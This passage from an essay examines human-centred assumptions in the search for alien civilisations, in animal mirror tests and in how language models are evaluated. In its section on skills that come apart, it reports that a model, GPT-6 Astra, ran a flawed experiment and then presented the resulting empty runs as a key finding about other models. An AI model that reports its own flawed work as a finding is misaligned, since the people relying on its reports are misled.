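where σ is the constant that relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. For the Sun's 4 × 10²⁶ watts and a radius of 3 × 10¹¹ metres, *T* is about 281 kelvin, or 8 °C. The shell would glow in infrared light with a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. Dyson therefore suggested looking for objects that are unusually bright in the infrared.

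A shell around a star would give off waste heat whatever its builders were like or wanted. But Dyson based the growth that would lead them to build one on an industrial society on Earth. Dust around stars also glows in the infrared, so a bright infrared source may well be natural. In 2015 astronomers reported that they had searched about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat.

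### Kardashev's extrapolation

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, as humanity did then. Type II uses the whole output of its star, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III uses that of its galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts. He assumed that human energy use would grow by 1% a year and saw no reason for this growth to slow much.

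The number of years to reach Type II is then

ln(4 × 10²⁶ / 4 × 10¹²) / ln 1.01 = ln 10¹⁴ / ln 1.01 ≈ 3,240,

which Kardashev gave as 3,200. The result is very sensitive to the rate. At 3% a year it would take about 1,090 years, and at 0.1% more than 32,000.

Kardashev added that energy use would equal the output of 100 billion stars after 5,800 years, about 2,600 years after equalling the output of one star. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so this part of the extrapolation would require a civilization to spread faster than light, which Kardashev knew was impossible.

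So far, energy use has grown faster than Dyson assumed. Energy industry statistics show that the world used about 155 exajoules in 1965 and 620 in 2023, an average increase of 2.4% a year. But the growth rate has fallen, from about 5% in the late 1960s to about 1.4% in the decade to 2023. World population growth, which Dyson's argument also relied on, peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, around the time he and Kardashev were writing, and is now below 1%.

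Sixty years of data cover less than 2% of Kardashev's 3,200 years. Like Forbes's first hauls, the data fit several patterns, including endless growth and growth that levels off.

Physics sets at least one limit on how much energy a civilization can use on its planet, because that energy ends up as heat. *Searching for Technosignatures* (Haqq-Misra, Berea et al., 2019) considers a world that uses about 10¹⁶ watts, equal to 7% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 7% more heat means a temperature 1.07^(1/4) ≈ 1.017 times as high, or about 5 °C warmer. If energy use grew 1% a year, humanity would reach that level in roughly 600 years. Further growth would have to take place mostly in space.

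In *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis treat Kardashev's figures as upper limits that no civilisation could quite reach, because no machine is perfectly efficient. They also speculate about "stellivores", civilisations that get their energy by consuming the matter of stars. Such civilisations would not be limited to the energy in starlight, but the idea extrapolates even further beyond anything humans have done.

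### Aliens with artificial intelligence

The astronomer Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, models aliens on a more recent technology, artificial intelligence. He suggests that it could speed up their progress so much that they soon stop using anything we can detect. He assumes that a technology improves a millionfold while it is detectable, which takes about 20 doublings (2²⁰ is roughly a million). If each doubling takes 100 years, as Garrett assumes for pre-industrial societies, the civilisation is detectable for 2,000 years. This falls to 500 years if each doubling takes 25 years, and to 100 if each takes five.

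The millionfold guess matters fairly little, since a factor of a trillion would only double these times. The model depends much more on the assumption that progress makes a civilisation undetectable. Human radio partly supports this, because a few powerful broadcasting masts have given way to billions of weak, directional devices. But waste heat would persist however advanced the technology, and Garrett recommends searching for it. He also notes that an old beacon could keep transmitting for thousands of years after its builders had moved on to other technology.

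### Whose history

Anthropologists have objected that these predictions generalise from one culture's idea of its own past. Denning (2006), in *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, finds that SETI researchers draw analogies with a single culture more often than they compare many, much as psychologists relied on Western students.

Denning's main example is the belief that intelligence leads to ever more complex technology. Humans have always used tools, but elaborate, lasting technology became common only tens of thousands of years after our species appeared. Many groups with the same abilities kept hunting and gathering with simple tools until outsiders forced them to change. Across all cultures, Denning finds no uniform internal trend towards greater complexity. The last Ice Age may have triggered a change that would have come anyway, or the change might never have happened without it.

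She also explains how plotting historical milestones on a graph can make change seem to accelerate even if it did not. Authors know and care more about recent events, so they divide the recent past into many milestones and the distant past into few. Garrett's doubling times for human knowledge are open to the same doubt, since someone has to decide what counts as a unit of knowledge.

*Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (Wright and Oman-Reagan, 2017) traces another assumption to nineteenth-century theories that ranked societies on a single scale from primitive to advanced, with Europe at the top. Social scientists have abandoned these theories, but similar ideas survive in claims that every civilisation either destroys itself or becomes wise. In Live Science's *To find intelligent alien life, humans may need to start thinking like*, the anthropologist Claire Webb also questions the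 idea that morals improve with technology.

Wright and Oman-Reagan also quote the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that aliens would have colonised the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". They point out that Hart's "we" includes the colonisers but not the people they colonised. Humans had settled nearly every habitable part of the planet thousands of years before European ships crossed the oceans, so Wright thinks the people who settled the Pacific would be better examples of explorers than Columbus.

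This criticism counts against using conquest as a model for aliens, but it may strengthen the case that they would spread. If people from many cultures migrated into new lands, migration is less likely to be a European peculiarity, but all of those people belonged to one species. Social scientists have not entirely given up on finding regularities across societies. Denning cites the archaeologist Bruce Trigger, who compared seven early civilisations and found important similarities as well as differences.

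In *Decolonizing technosignatures*, the astronomer Neilson (2026) argues that astronomers are really searching for pollution, because they can recognise technology only where it departs strongly from nature. Their targets include industrial gases, wasted light and Dyson spheres, which would require the destruction of planets. Neilson, who is of Mi'kmaw and settler identity, contrasts this with Indigenous ways of knowing that treat animals, water and air as kin. A society that lived by such principles might leave no trace we could detect. He suggests that its technology might even support nature, so that its planet would show the usual signs of life, but more strongly than expected.

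Neilson stretches the word "pollution" to cover a deliberate radio beacon, which need not harm anything. But he is right that failing to find polluters doesn't show how many gentler societies there are. A society we cannot detect isn't necessarily gentle either, since it might be far away or good at hiding.

### Looking for what can be seen

SETI researchers can reply that a search has to target what is detectable, whether or not it is typical. Denning quotes the astronomer Jill Tarter, who defined intelligence for this purpose as the ability to build and operate large transmitters. Tarter knew the definition was anthropomorphic, but thought nothing could be done about these biases until someone found a different example.

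It can make sense to look for unusual civilisations, because they may be easier to detect. A transmitter 100 times as powerful as a typical one is detectable from 10 times as far away, and so in a volume of space 1,000 times as large. If only 1 civilisation in 100 has such a transmitter and civilisations are evenly spread, there will be 1,000 of these powerful transmitters in range for every 99 typical ones. About 91% of detectable civilisations would then be unusual, and astronomers who looked only for typical ones would miss them.

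But if searchers succeed, they would repeat the musky angler's mistake by taking the first civilisation they find as typical. Tarter's reply justifies looking for transmitters, but not assuming that intelligent beings usually build them.

A second reply is to people who explain the lack of signals by what aliens want, suggesting that they may have no interest in expansion or prefer to keep quiet. Wright and Oman-Reagan call this the "monocultural fallacy", because such an explanation works only if it applies to every member of every civilisation for as long as each one lasts. If 1,000 civilisations each independently had a 99% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

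The calculation assumes many civilisations making independent choices. With only five, the chance that all stay quiet would be 95%. A physical obstacle, such as the difficulty of travelling between stars, could also affect all of them at once. Even so, the reply exposes a weakness in many proposals that try to avoid anthropocentrism. Someone who says advanced beings would never build a Dyson sphere is generalising about all aliens, just as Dyson did when he said they would.

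### Stating the assumptions

Researchers have also developed ways to state what a search assumes. In 2018 Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar measured how much of the "cosmic haystack" radio searches had covered. Their haystack has eight dimensions, including the signal's direction, frequency, bandwidth and strength. A search that covers a tenth of the range in each dimension covers only 10⁻⁸ of the whole. They estimated that the large surveys together had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is like searching eight cubic metres of the world's oceans.

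The small fraction searched so far shows how little anyone can conclude from a failure to find signals. But that fraction depends on the dimensions of the search, which are those of a radio transmission, and on the limits people chose for each one. Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2019) cite another estimate, restricted to very powerful signals between 1,000 and 2,000 megahertz, in which the fraction searched could be as high as 10⁻⁵. A small fraction also means little without an idea of how common the target is. For example, a single glass of seawater is enough to find bacteria but probably not fish.

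Sofia Sheikh's nine "axes of merit", published in 2020, help researchers to compare different kinds of search. Four of them are practical:

- whether suitable instruments exist;
- what the search costs;
- what else astronomers would learn from it;
- how strong the signal would be.

The other five concern the technosignature itself:

- how long it lasts;
- how easily nature could imitate it;
- how far it goes beyond present human technology;
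- whether any technological civilisation would be bound to produce it;
- how much it would reveal about its makers.

These axes separate questions that people tend to conflate. Waste heat scores well on inevitability but badly on ambiguity, because dust produces it too. A radio beacon is much less ambiguous but not inevitable. The axis that measures distance from human technology still uses humans as the standard, though it does so explicitly. People who know only one technological species also still have to judge what is inevitable. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) note in *The Search for Technosignatures* that researchers would score the same search differently and disagree about which axes matter most.

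### Ten futures for the Earth

Kardashev extended one trend into one future, but Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) tried to cover many possible futures in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, another paper in the series. They combined options for the economy, politics, society and technology into 5,760 possible futures. They then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, such as a single ruler over a society without hierarchy, and merged similar ones until ten remained. For each, they asked how people would meet needs such as food and safety, and worked out what technology would exist in 1,000 years. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments and descriptions, which the researchers checked and corrected.

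The table shows five of the ten. For comparison, Earth's air contained 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before agriculture and contains about 420 in the model of the present day.

| Scenario | Yearly growth in energy use | Carbon dioxide in Earth's air (parts per million) | Other large-scale signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 0.12% | 11,000 | City lights, radio beacon |
| Living with the Land | None | 290 | None |
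| Transhumanism | None | 280 | City lights, radio beacons |
| Deus Ex Machina | 0.98% | 280 | Machines all over Mars and throughout Venus's atmosphere |
| Out of Eden | None | 280 | Settlements on 88% of Mars |

Only one scenario comes close to Kardashev's 1%, and in it machines have replaced humans as the source of growth. This is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because Haqq-Misra and his colleagues assumed that each person uses 75 gigajoules a year, about today's average, so energy use can grow only if the population does. They also say that the scenarios are not forecasts and that counting them does not give probabilities.

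The scenarios are more useful for showing what a search could miss. In three of them, the Earth's air looks as it did before agriculture, although technology has spread through the Solar System. An astronomer studying that Earth from another star might conclude that it has life but no technology. This supports Neilson's point that astronomers can miss technology that leaves a planet's air clean. The machines in Deus Ex Machina are not gentle, however, since they have transformed two other planets.

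All ten futures start from the Earth today and assume that humans have neither died out nor split into several species. Human needs shape the technology. The consistency check depends on what the researchers found plausible. They rejected every future without a government but kept Deus Ex Machina, in which machines travel faster than light, although no known physics provides a way to do this. A later paper in the series, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), simulated each scenario 200 times with random variation. Out of Eden never collapsed, while Big Brother collapsed nearly ten times on average. These results also depend on what the modellers assumed about each society.

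Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, admit that alien technology may have nothing in common with ours, in which case the Earth would be a misleading guide. They answer that nobody can design a telescope to find something unknown. That is a good reason to start with the Earth when designing instruments, but not to expect those instruments to find most of the alien technology that exists.

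### Searching for anomalies by machine

Another approach is to look for anything unusual and work out afterwards what it is. Garrett recommends such searches, and Djorgovski thinks that applying machine learning to large surveys can make them more objective and less anthropocentric. Webb disagrees, because people train machine learning programs on the kinds of signal they expect aliens to send.

Webb's objection is strongest for programs that learn from examples. In 2023 a team used machine learning to search observations of 820 stars from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The program picked out eight interesting signals that earlier analyses had missed, though none reappeared when the team looked again. The team had trained it on simulated narrow-band radio signals, much like those Drake looked for in 1960, so it searched faster than people could but for a kind of signal they had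 already thought of.

Searching with programs that learn what is normal and flag whatever differs requires fewer assumptions about aliens. People still have to decide what to measure and how different something must be to count as an anomaly. Vidal and colleagues note that an anomaly is always relative to a chosen baseline. A program that flags one object in a million would flag 1,000 in a survey of a billion stars, and astronomers would then have to choose which to study. Their ideas about what aliens might build could easily influence that choice.

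Simple mathematical measures, such as how orderly a signal is, do not avoid the problem either, because natural signals can also be orderly. Pulsars send out extremely regular pulses, and their discoverers briefly wondered whether these came from aliens. Kardashev suspected that two strong radio sources were artificial, but they turned out to be quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. Searches for anomalies are still worthwhile, partly because they lead to discoveries like these even when there are no aliens.

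A program can also only find anomalies in the data it receives. If aliens communicate by some means that no instrument records, better software won't detect it. And if some artificial process were occurring around most stars, a program that learned from those stars would classify it as normal.

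## Animal and artificial minds judged by the human one

Psychologists can test animals, and anyone can test a computer program, so people can check how good a model the human mind is for other minds. Nobody can run such tests on the inhabitants of another planet.

French (1990) illustrates the difficulty with a parable in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. On a Nordic island, seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows, and two philosophers are trying to define flight. None of their definitions works, because a thrown pebble also moves through the air, smoke also stays up, and penguins also have wings and feathers. They settle on a test in which they watch two radar screens, one tracking a seagull and the other a machine. If they can never tell which is which, they will agree that the machine can fly.

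The Seagull Test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but helicopters, bats and hummingbirds would also fail it. French suspects that only seagulls would pass, perhaps only those from that island. The philosophers know this, so they treat a pass as proof of flight but draw no conclusion from a failure. The test misleads only people who take a failure to mean that something can't fly.

French criticised the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. French agreed that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought the test detected only human intelligence. An interrogator could ask both candidates to rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear or for a glamorous film star, or dry leaves as hiding places. People answer such questions using associations built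 up over a lifetime. A being exactly like us, but with eyes on its knees, would have different associations with bicycles and crowded hallways. Enough questions would distinguish it from a human, even though the position of its eyes has no bearing on its intelligence.

French concluded that only something that had experienced the world as humans do could pass the Turing test. Everything he knew of with human associations had acquired them by living a human life, and he took this to be the only way. His conclusion now looks too strong, because people write a great deal about teddy bears and piles of leaves, and a program can learn many of the associations from text. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a particular kind of person. The judges took the program for the human 73% of the time.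 They had not prepared French's questions, which require polling people beforehand, so a stricter interrogator might have identified the program more often.

### Morgan's canon and its critics

Victorian naturalists collected stories of clever animals and often explained the behaviour by humanlike reasoning. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against this, now known as Morgan's canon. It forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's dog Tony learned to open a garden gate by putting his head through the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch. Morgan had watched him learn, but a visitor who saw only the result might have thought that Tony understood latches.

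Morgan's evidence about Tony came from watching him learn, not from the canon. A simpler explanation isn't true just because it is simpler. The canon also relies on a ranking of faculties from low to high, which puts human reasoning at the top. Morgan later added that the canon allows an explanation based on a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty.

In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in animals or animal-like traits in humans. He argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, similar mental processes probably cause the behaviour, since otherwise evolution must have produced it in two different ways within a short time. Shared ancestry supports this argument because its conclusion is about relatives, whereas it undermined Huygens's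 argument from American animals to the animals of other planets. The support is strong for chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours some six or seven million years ago, but much weaker for fish, which have evolved apart from us for more than 400 million years.

In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner named another error "anthropofabulation". *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes it as defining a mental ability by the human version and also exaggerating how well humans perform. The animal then has to match an idealised human. An obvious precaution is to give real humans the same test.

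### Mirrors

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised a test of whether animals recognise themselves. He let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, anaesthetised them, and put dye on parts of their faces that they could not see directly. When they woke and saw the mirror, they touched the marks. Many researchers regard passing this test as a sign of self-awareness. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* suggests, more specifically, that passing the test requires an animal to be aware of its body as a lasting object in the world. This awareness involves more than telling its own movements from other events, but it doesn't require the animal to think about its own thoughts.

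Humans do not always pass the mark test. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, put the pass rate at about 65% for infants by 18 months, and some people never pass. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in rural Kenya in which only two of 82 children passed or showed any interest in the mark. Culture or a lack of experience with mirrors may explain this. Nobody concludes that the other 80 had no sense of self, so concluding this about an animal from its failure alone would be anthropofabulation.

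Elephants failed the mirror test in 1989. Daniel Povinelli found that they could use a mirror to locate hidden food but did not touch marks on their own heads. The mirror was much smaller than an elephant and stood outside the enclosure. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss put a mirror about 2.5 metres square inside an enclosure at the Bronx Zoo in New York. As *Legal Personhood for Animals* recounts, one elephant, Happy, passed.

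Happy's success shows that an Asian elephant can pass the mirror test, so the earlier failure did not reflect a limit of the species. It does not prove that the size of the mirror made the difference, because the two experiments used different elephants, and those in the Bronx could also touch the mirror and look behind it. The other Bronx elephants failed, perhaps because they did not recognise themselves, or perhaps because they regularly cover themselves in dust and mud and so did not care about a spot.

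Researchers can avoid this problem by testing without mirrors. In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, Dale and Plotnik (2017) had elephants stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to it and pass the stick to a person. The elephants couldn't pass the stick while their weight held down the mat. They stepped off significantly more often than in control trials, where they didn't need to. The task measures a similar kind of bodily awareness without requiring an interest in reflections.

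Another way is to check that the animal cares about marks. In *Wild recognition*, Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025) used a laser pointer to put spots of light on 51 wild baboons. The baboons often responded to a spot on an arm or leg that they could see directly, but hardly ever to one on the face that they could see only in a mirror. Their failure is much more informative than an elephant's because it can't be due to indifference to marks, but it does not show that baboons could never learn. Rhesus monkeys usually fail as well, but Kohda and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys began to use mirrors to examine themselves after training that combined visible marks with sensations on the skin.

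### A fish that scrapes its throat

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, so it has good reason to notice spots. Kohda and colleagues put ten of them in tanks with mirrors. Seven attacked their reflections at first. Over the next few days they stopped fighting and behaved oddly in front of the mirror, such as by swimming upside down. They did not do this when they saw another wrasse through glass.

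The researchers then injected a small brown mark that resembled a parasite under the skin of eight fish, four of them at the throat. A wrasse cannot touch its throat, but fish scrape themselves against surfaces to remove irritants. The throat-marked fish scraped when they could see a coloured mark in the mirror. They did not respond to a transparent injection, or to a coloured mark when there was no mirror. If they had taken the reflection for another fish with a parasite, they should have bitten the mirror, since that is how they clean other fish.

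Reviewers disagreed about the study, and the journal published a commentary by de Waal alongside it. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, de Waal objects that nobody can tell whether the fish swam upside down to test the reflection, or whether they were looking at themselves at all. He thinks calling their behaviour self-inspection requires "generous interpretations". His position is a little surprising because he coined "anthropodenial", but his argument from kinship never offered much support for claims about fish. Kohda and colleagues admitted that the fish might have felt the injected marks, and that sight and touch together might have caused the scraping.

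Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues then tested some of these objections in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022). They report that all 14 new fish scraped their throats after receiving a brown mark, but only with a mirror present. Fish given deeper injections scraped without a mirror, which suggests that they could feel the deeper injections but not the shallow ones. Blue and green marks caused no scraping, so an experimenter who had used only blue marks would have concluded that the species fails the test.

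These results mostly answer the objection about touch, but some process other than self-recognition may still lead the fish to scrape. If so, researchers have to explain why the same process could not account for the chimpanzees' behaviour.

It can be reasonable to demand more evidence from a fish than from an ape. Suppose, with invented figures, that an animal that recognises itself is ten times as likely to pass the mirror test as one that does not. Someone who gives chimpanzees a 50% prior probability of recognising themselves should move to 91% after a pass, while the same result should move someone who gives fish 5%, because they are such distant relatives, to 34%. But someone who stays at 5% is assuming that a fish would be just as likely to scrape at the mark without recognising itself, and should suggest how.

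Some researchers who credit fish with self-awareness have made the opposite mistake of attributing it too widely. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025), which tested nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror, concludes that self-awareness evolved at least 450 million years ago and is probably widespread among vertebrates. That is possible, but cleaner wrasse depend for food on spotting marks on skin and dealing repeatedly with the same individuals. They may have evolved an ability that most fish lack, so this one species is weak evidence about vertebrates in general.

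### Chess without conversation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any chess program able to beat everyone would be generally intelligent. Such a program, he thought, might answer an invitation to play by saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It could not hold a conversation, but it could examine about 200 million chess positions a second.

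Hofstadter based his guess on psychological research as well as on the fact that chess champions can also hold a conversation. Psychologists had found that masters recognise meaningful patterns on the board and do not search through vastly more moves than weaker players. It seemed likely that a program would need a similar ability to recognise patterns, and that this ability would be useful for much else. The research was good evidence about how people play chess, but it did not rule out other methods. Studying human masters could not have revealed a method that required billions of calculations per move.

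Douglas Hofstadter saw that it was a mistake to assume chess requires deep thinking. After Garry Kasparov lost a game to an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, Hofstadter told a reporter that a computer could bypass such thinking in chess, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings.

Changing one's mind in this way can be honest learning or an excuse. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains of a "shell game" in which people deny that AI will do something, then, once it has, say that nobody ever doubted it and name a new feat that would really impress them. A revision is more convincing if it explains what the old test failed to measure, as Hofstadter's did, and if it also commits its author to a new test.

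### Two biases in testing language models

Language models are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers judge these models by the human standard in two mistaken ways.

The first, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is taking every failure as a sign that the model lacks the ability, when something else about the test may have caused it. Psychologists distinguish performance from competence, as when a student knows the material but fails an exam out of nerves. Researchers usually apply this distinction to models only to explain away successes.

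A researcher can test a language model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". But this also tests whether the model can answer questions *about* grammar. The researcher could instead check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared the two methods and found that the second method often gave better results.

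In another case, people outperformed language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

Similarly, models tend to solve more problems when they have more time to write out intermediate steps, much as a student who fails at mental arithmetic may succeed with pen and paper.

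The danger is that defenders of a model can blame any failure on something other than the ability being tested. In one dispute, models that could solve puzzles about sequences of letters did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models could not really reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version required counting, which the models did badly. Such a defence is useful only if it leads to a test that removes the suspected obstacle and leaves the rest of the task unchanged, as Lampinen's did. If the model still fails that test, the obstacle does not explain the failure.

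The second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by a method humans do not use. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like the hours on a clock, and found that it treated numbers as angles and combined them as rotations. To add 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

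Hardly anyone does sums this way, but the method works for any pair of numbers, including pairs the network never saw in training, on which a program that had only memorised a table of answers would fail. Millière and Rathkopf consider the network competent because its method is general, whether or not it works as people do. The same network also illustrates the first bias. For a while it had learned the general method but still gave wrong answers, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered.

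Humans are the only undisputed example of a mind that thinks in language, which someone might take as a reason to make the human way the standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start by looking for abilities like ours, but researchers should treat these abilities as a guide to the search, not as requirements. If the definition of an ability includes being made of neurons, no experiment could find that ability in a computer. Critics can still hold that understanding requires more than a general method, but they need to say what else it requires, and the answer cannot just be "being human".

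### Feelings in fluent text

People also make the opposite mistake. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It used simple rules to rearrange a person's statements, mainly into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write it, but she still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

When a person describes sadness fluently, the description is good evidence that they have felt it, because people seldom describe sadness well without having felt it. A language model has learned from millions of such descriptions. If it would write "I feel sad" equally often whether or not it felt anything, the sentence is not evidence either way. Researchers would have to look for evidence that the training text does not explain, such as facts about what happens inside the model.

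Experts also describe machines in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They accept that such terms are often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them can hold back research. One such assumption is that a model must reason in ordinary language. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines an internal state without putting its steps into words, and does better on reasoning tests when it repeats this process more often. Anyone who assumed that models reason only in words would have missed this ability, so attributing a human trait to a machine can lead people to underestimate it.

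### Skills that come apart

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so employers and teachers can reasonably infer one ability from another. This inference is much less reliable for AI systems.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She called the central construction "some alien craziness" and found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. A computer had checked the proof, but almost no human yet understood any of the results. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson reports that in November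 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. The title mocks "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 that portrayed language models as stringing words together by probability, without understanding.

In the same month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six leading models did on tasks that the research group Epoch AI had drawn from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

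An earlier round shows more clearly what goes wrong. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model got 11 tasks, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt without help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This kind of auxiliary oversight would be surprising in a person with a gift for mathematics.

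The contrast is real, but part of it may come from how people set up the tasks. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try again until it succeeds, whereas Epoch allowed one attempt at work that only people could judge. A list of 372 solved problems also doesn't show how many others the models tried and failed to solve. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart from Epoch's set because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so results on the remaining tasks slightly understate how well the models can do Epoch's work. Epoch also may not have tested the systems that found the proofs.

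Even so, people could easily repeat Hofstadter's error by expecting too much or too little of the models. Someone who knew only about the proofs might expect them to excel at every part of research, while someone who knew only about the botched experiment might expect them to be hopeless at mathematics. Both would be assuming a connection between skills that they had observed only in humans.

### Whether AI is a second example

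Djorgovski calls AI "effectively an alien intelligence" and hopes it will help people understand minds on other planets. He points out that it differs from biological intelligence in its materials, its structure and the principles it works on. If AI were an independent example of a mind, people would no longer have to rely on the human one.

Language models learn from human writing, and people then train them further to behave in ways that people want, so what they learn is not independent of us. When a model expresses a fear of death or divides the world into the same categories as we do, it may have learned this from us. Such likenesses are no better evidence about minds in general than the jaguar's likeness to the lion was about animals on Jupiter.

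Differences are more informative. If a system trained on human text has a skill but lacks something that always accompanies that skill in humans, the skill does not require it. Deep Blue showed that world-class chess does not require the ability to hold a conversation. The recent proofs show that advanced mathematics does not require a body, a childhood or a brain made of cells. One example is enough to show what is possible, even if it is not independent. An example would have to be independent to show what minds are usually like or what they must have in common.

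Some programs depend less on human examples. AlphaZero, introduced by the AI company DeepMind in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. In training it came to play many of the openings that human masters favour. Because it had never seen a human game, this is good evidence that the openings suit chess itself and not just human players. But people invented chess, chose the goal of winning and designed the program. AlphaZero therefore provides nearly independent evidence about how to play a human game well, but it is far from a second example of a mind.

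## What unobserved minds would know and want

People who predict what an unobserved mind would know or want rely partly on constraints that any mind would face, such as limited time, and partly on what they know about humans. The table separates these two kinds of premise for four things that distant minds might share with us.

| Supposedly shared | Premise from general constraints | Premise from human examples |
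|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Time, space and materials are limited, and few very simple procedures exist | Minds cope with these limits by thinking of objects, causes and goals as we do |
| Language | Numbers have the same factors everywhere | The receiver connects symbols and pictures with things as we do |
| Means | Most goals take time and resources to reach | The agent is a single planner with lasting goals |
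| Values | Cooperation can benefit beings that meet repeatedly | Fairness, care for the young and kindness to strangers are typical |

### Ideas that any mind might find

The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that we could converse with aliens who were willing to cooperate, because they would think much as we do. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it needs ways to keep track of them. He also proposed a "sparseness principle": a few ideas are so much simpler than their alternatives that any evolving mind will find them first.

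Minsky's evidence came from Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols by following a short list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the few thousand simplest. Most of them stopped, erased their input or went round in circles. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, over and over. This is a form of counting, and Minsky inferred that a growing mind would find counting long before any alternative to it.

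The experiment is suggestive, but its measure of simplicity has a human origin. Alan Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and another kind of machine might make counting harder and something else easier. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, but doing so takes extra rules, and even a few matter a great deal in programs this short. Evolution also keeps whatever helps organisms to reproduce, rather than trying out programs in order of length.

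Minsky also pointed out how rigid arithmetic is. Anyone who decides that 139 and 145 are the same number has to accept that 6 equals 0, and so that 4 + 5 = 3. He called such systems useless for keeping track of real things, but people use one whenever they read a clock. A creature that lived by the tides might learn numbers that cycle before numbers that go on forever. It could still discover ordinary arithmetic, but it might not expect strangers to start with it.

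His argument that minds need the idea of an object is stronger. A scene with 50 features, each either present or absent, has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, about a quadrillion. A mind that treated every version as new would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. To learn, a mind has to divide scenes into parts that tend to stay together, although it need not choose the same parts as we do.

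Minsky took a feature of English grammar as a sign that minds always look for a cause. English speakers say "It soon will start to rain", supplying a subject although nobody is doing anything. But in Spanish the single word *llueve* is a complete sentence, with no "it", so his example is evidence about English, and at most about some human languages.

Minsky admitted that his arguments were "very weak". He also thought they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival and control of the physical world.

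### One universe, possibly many sciences

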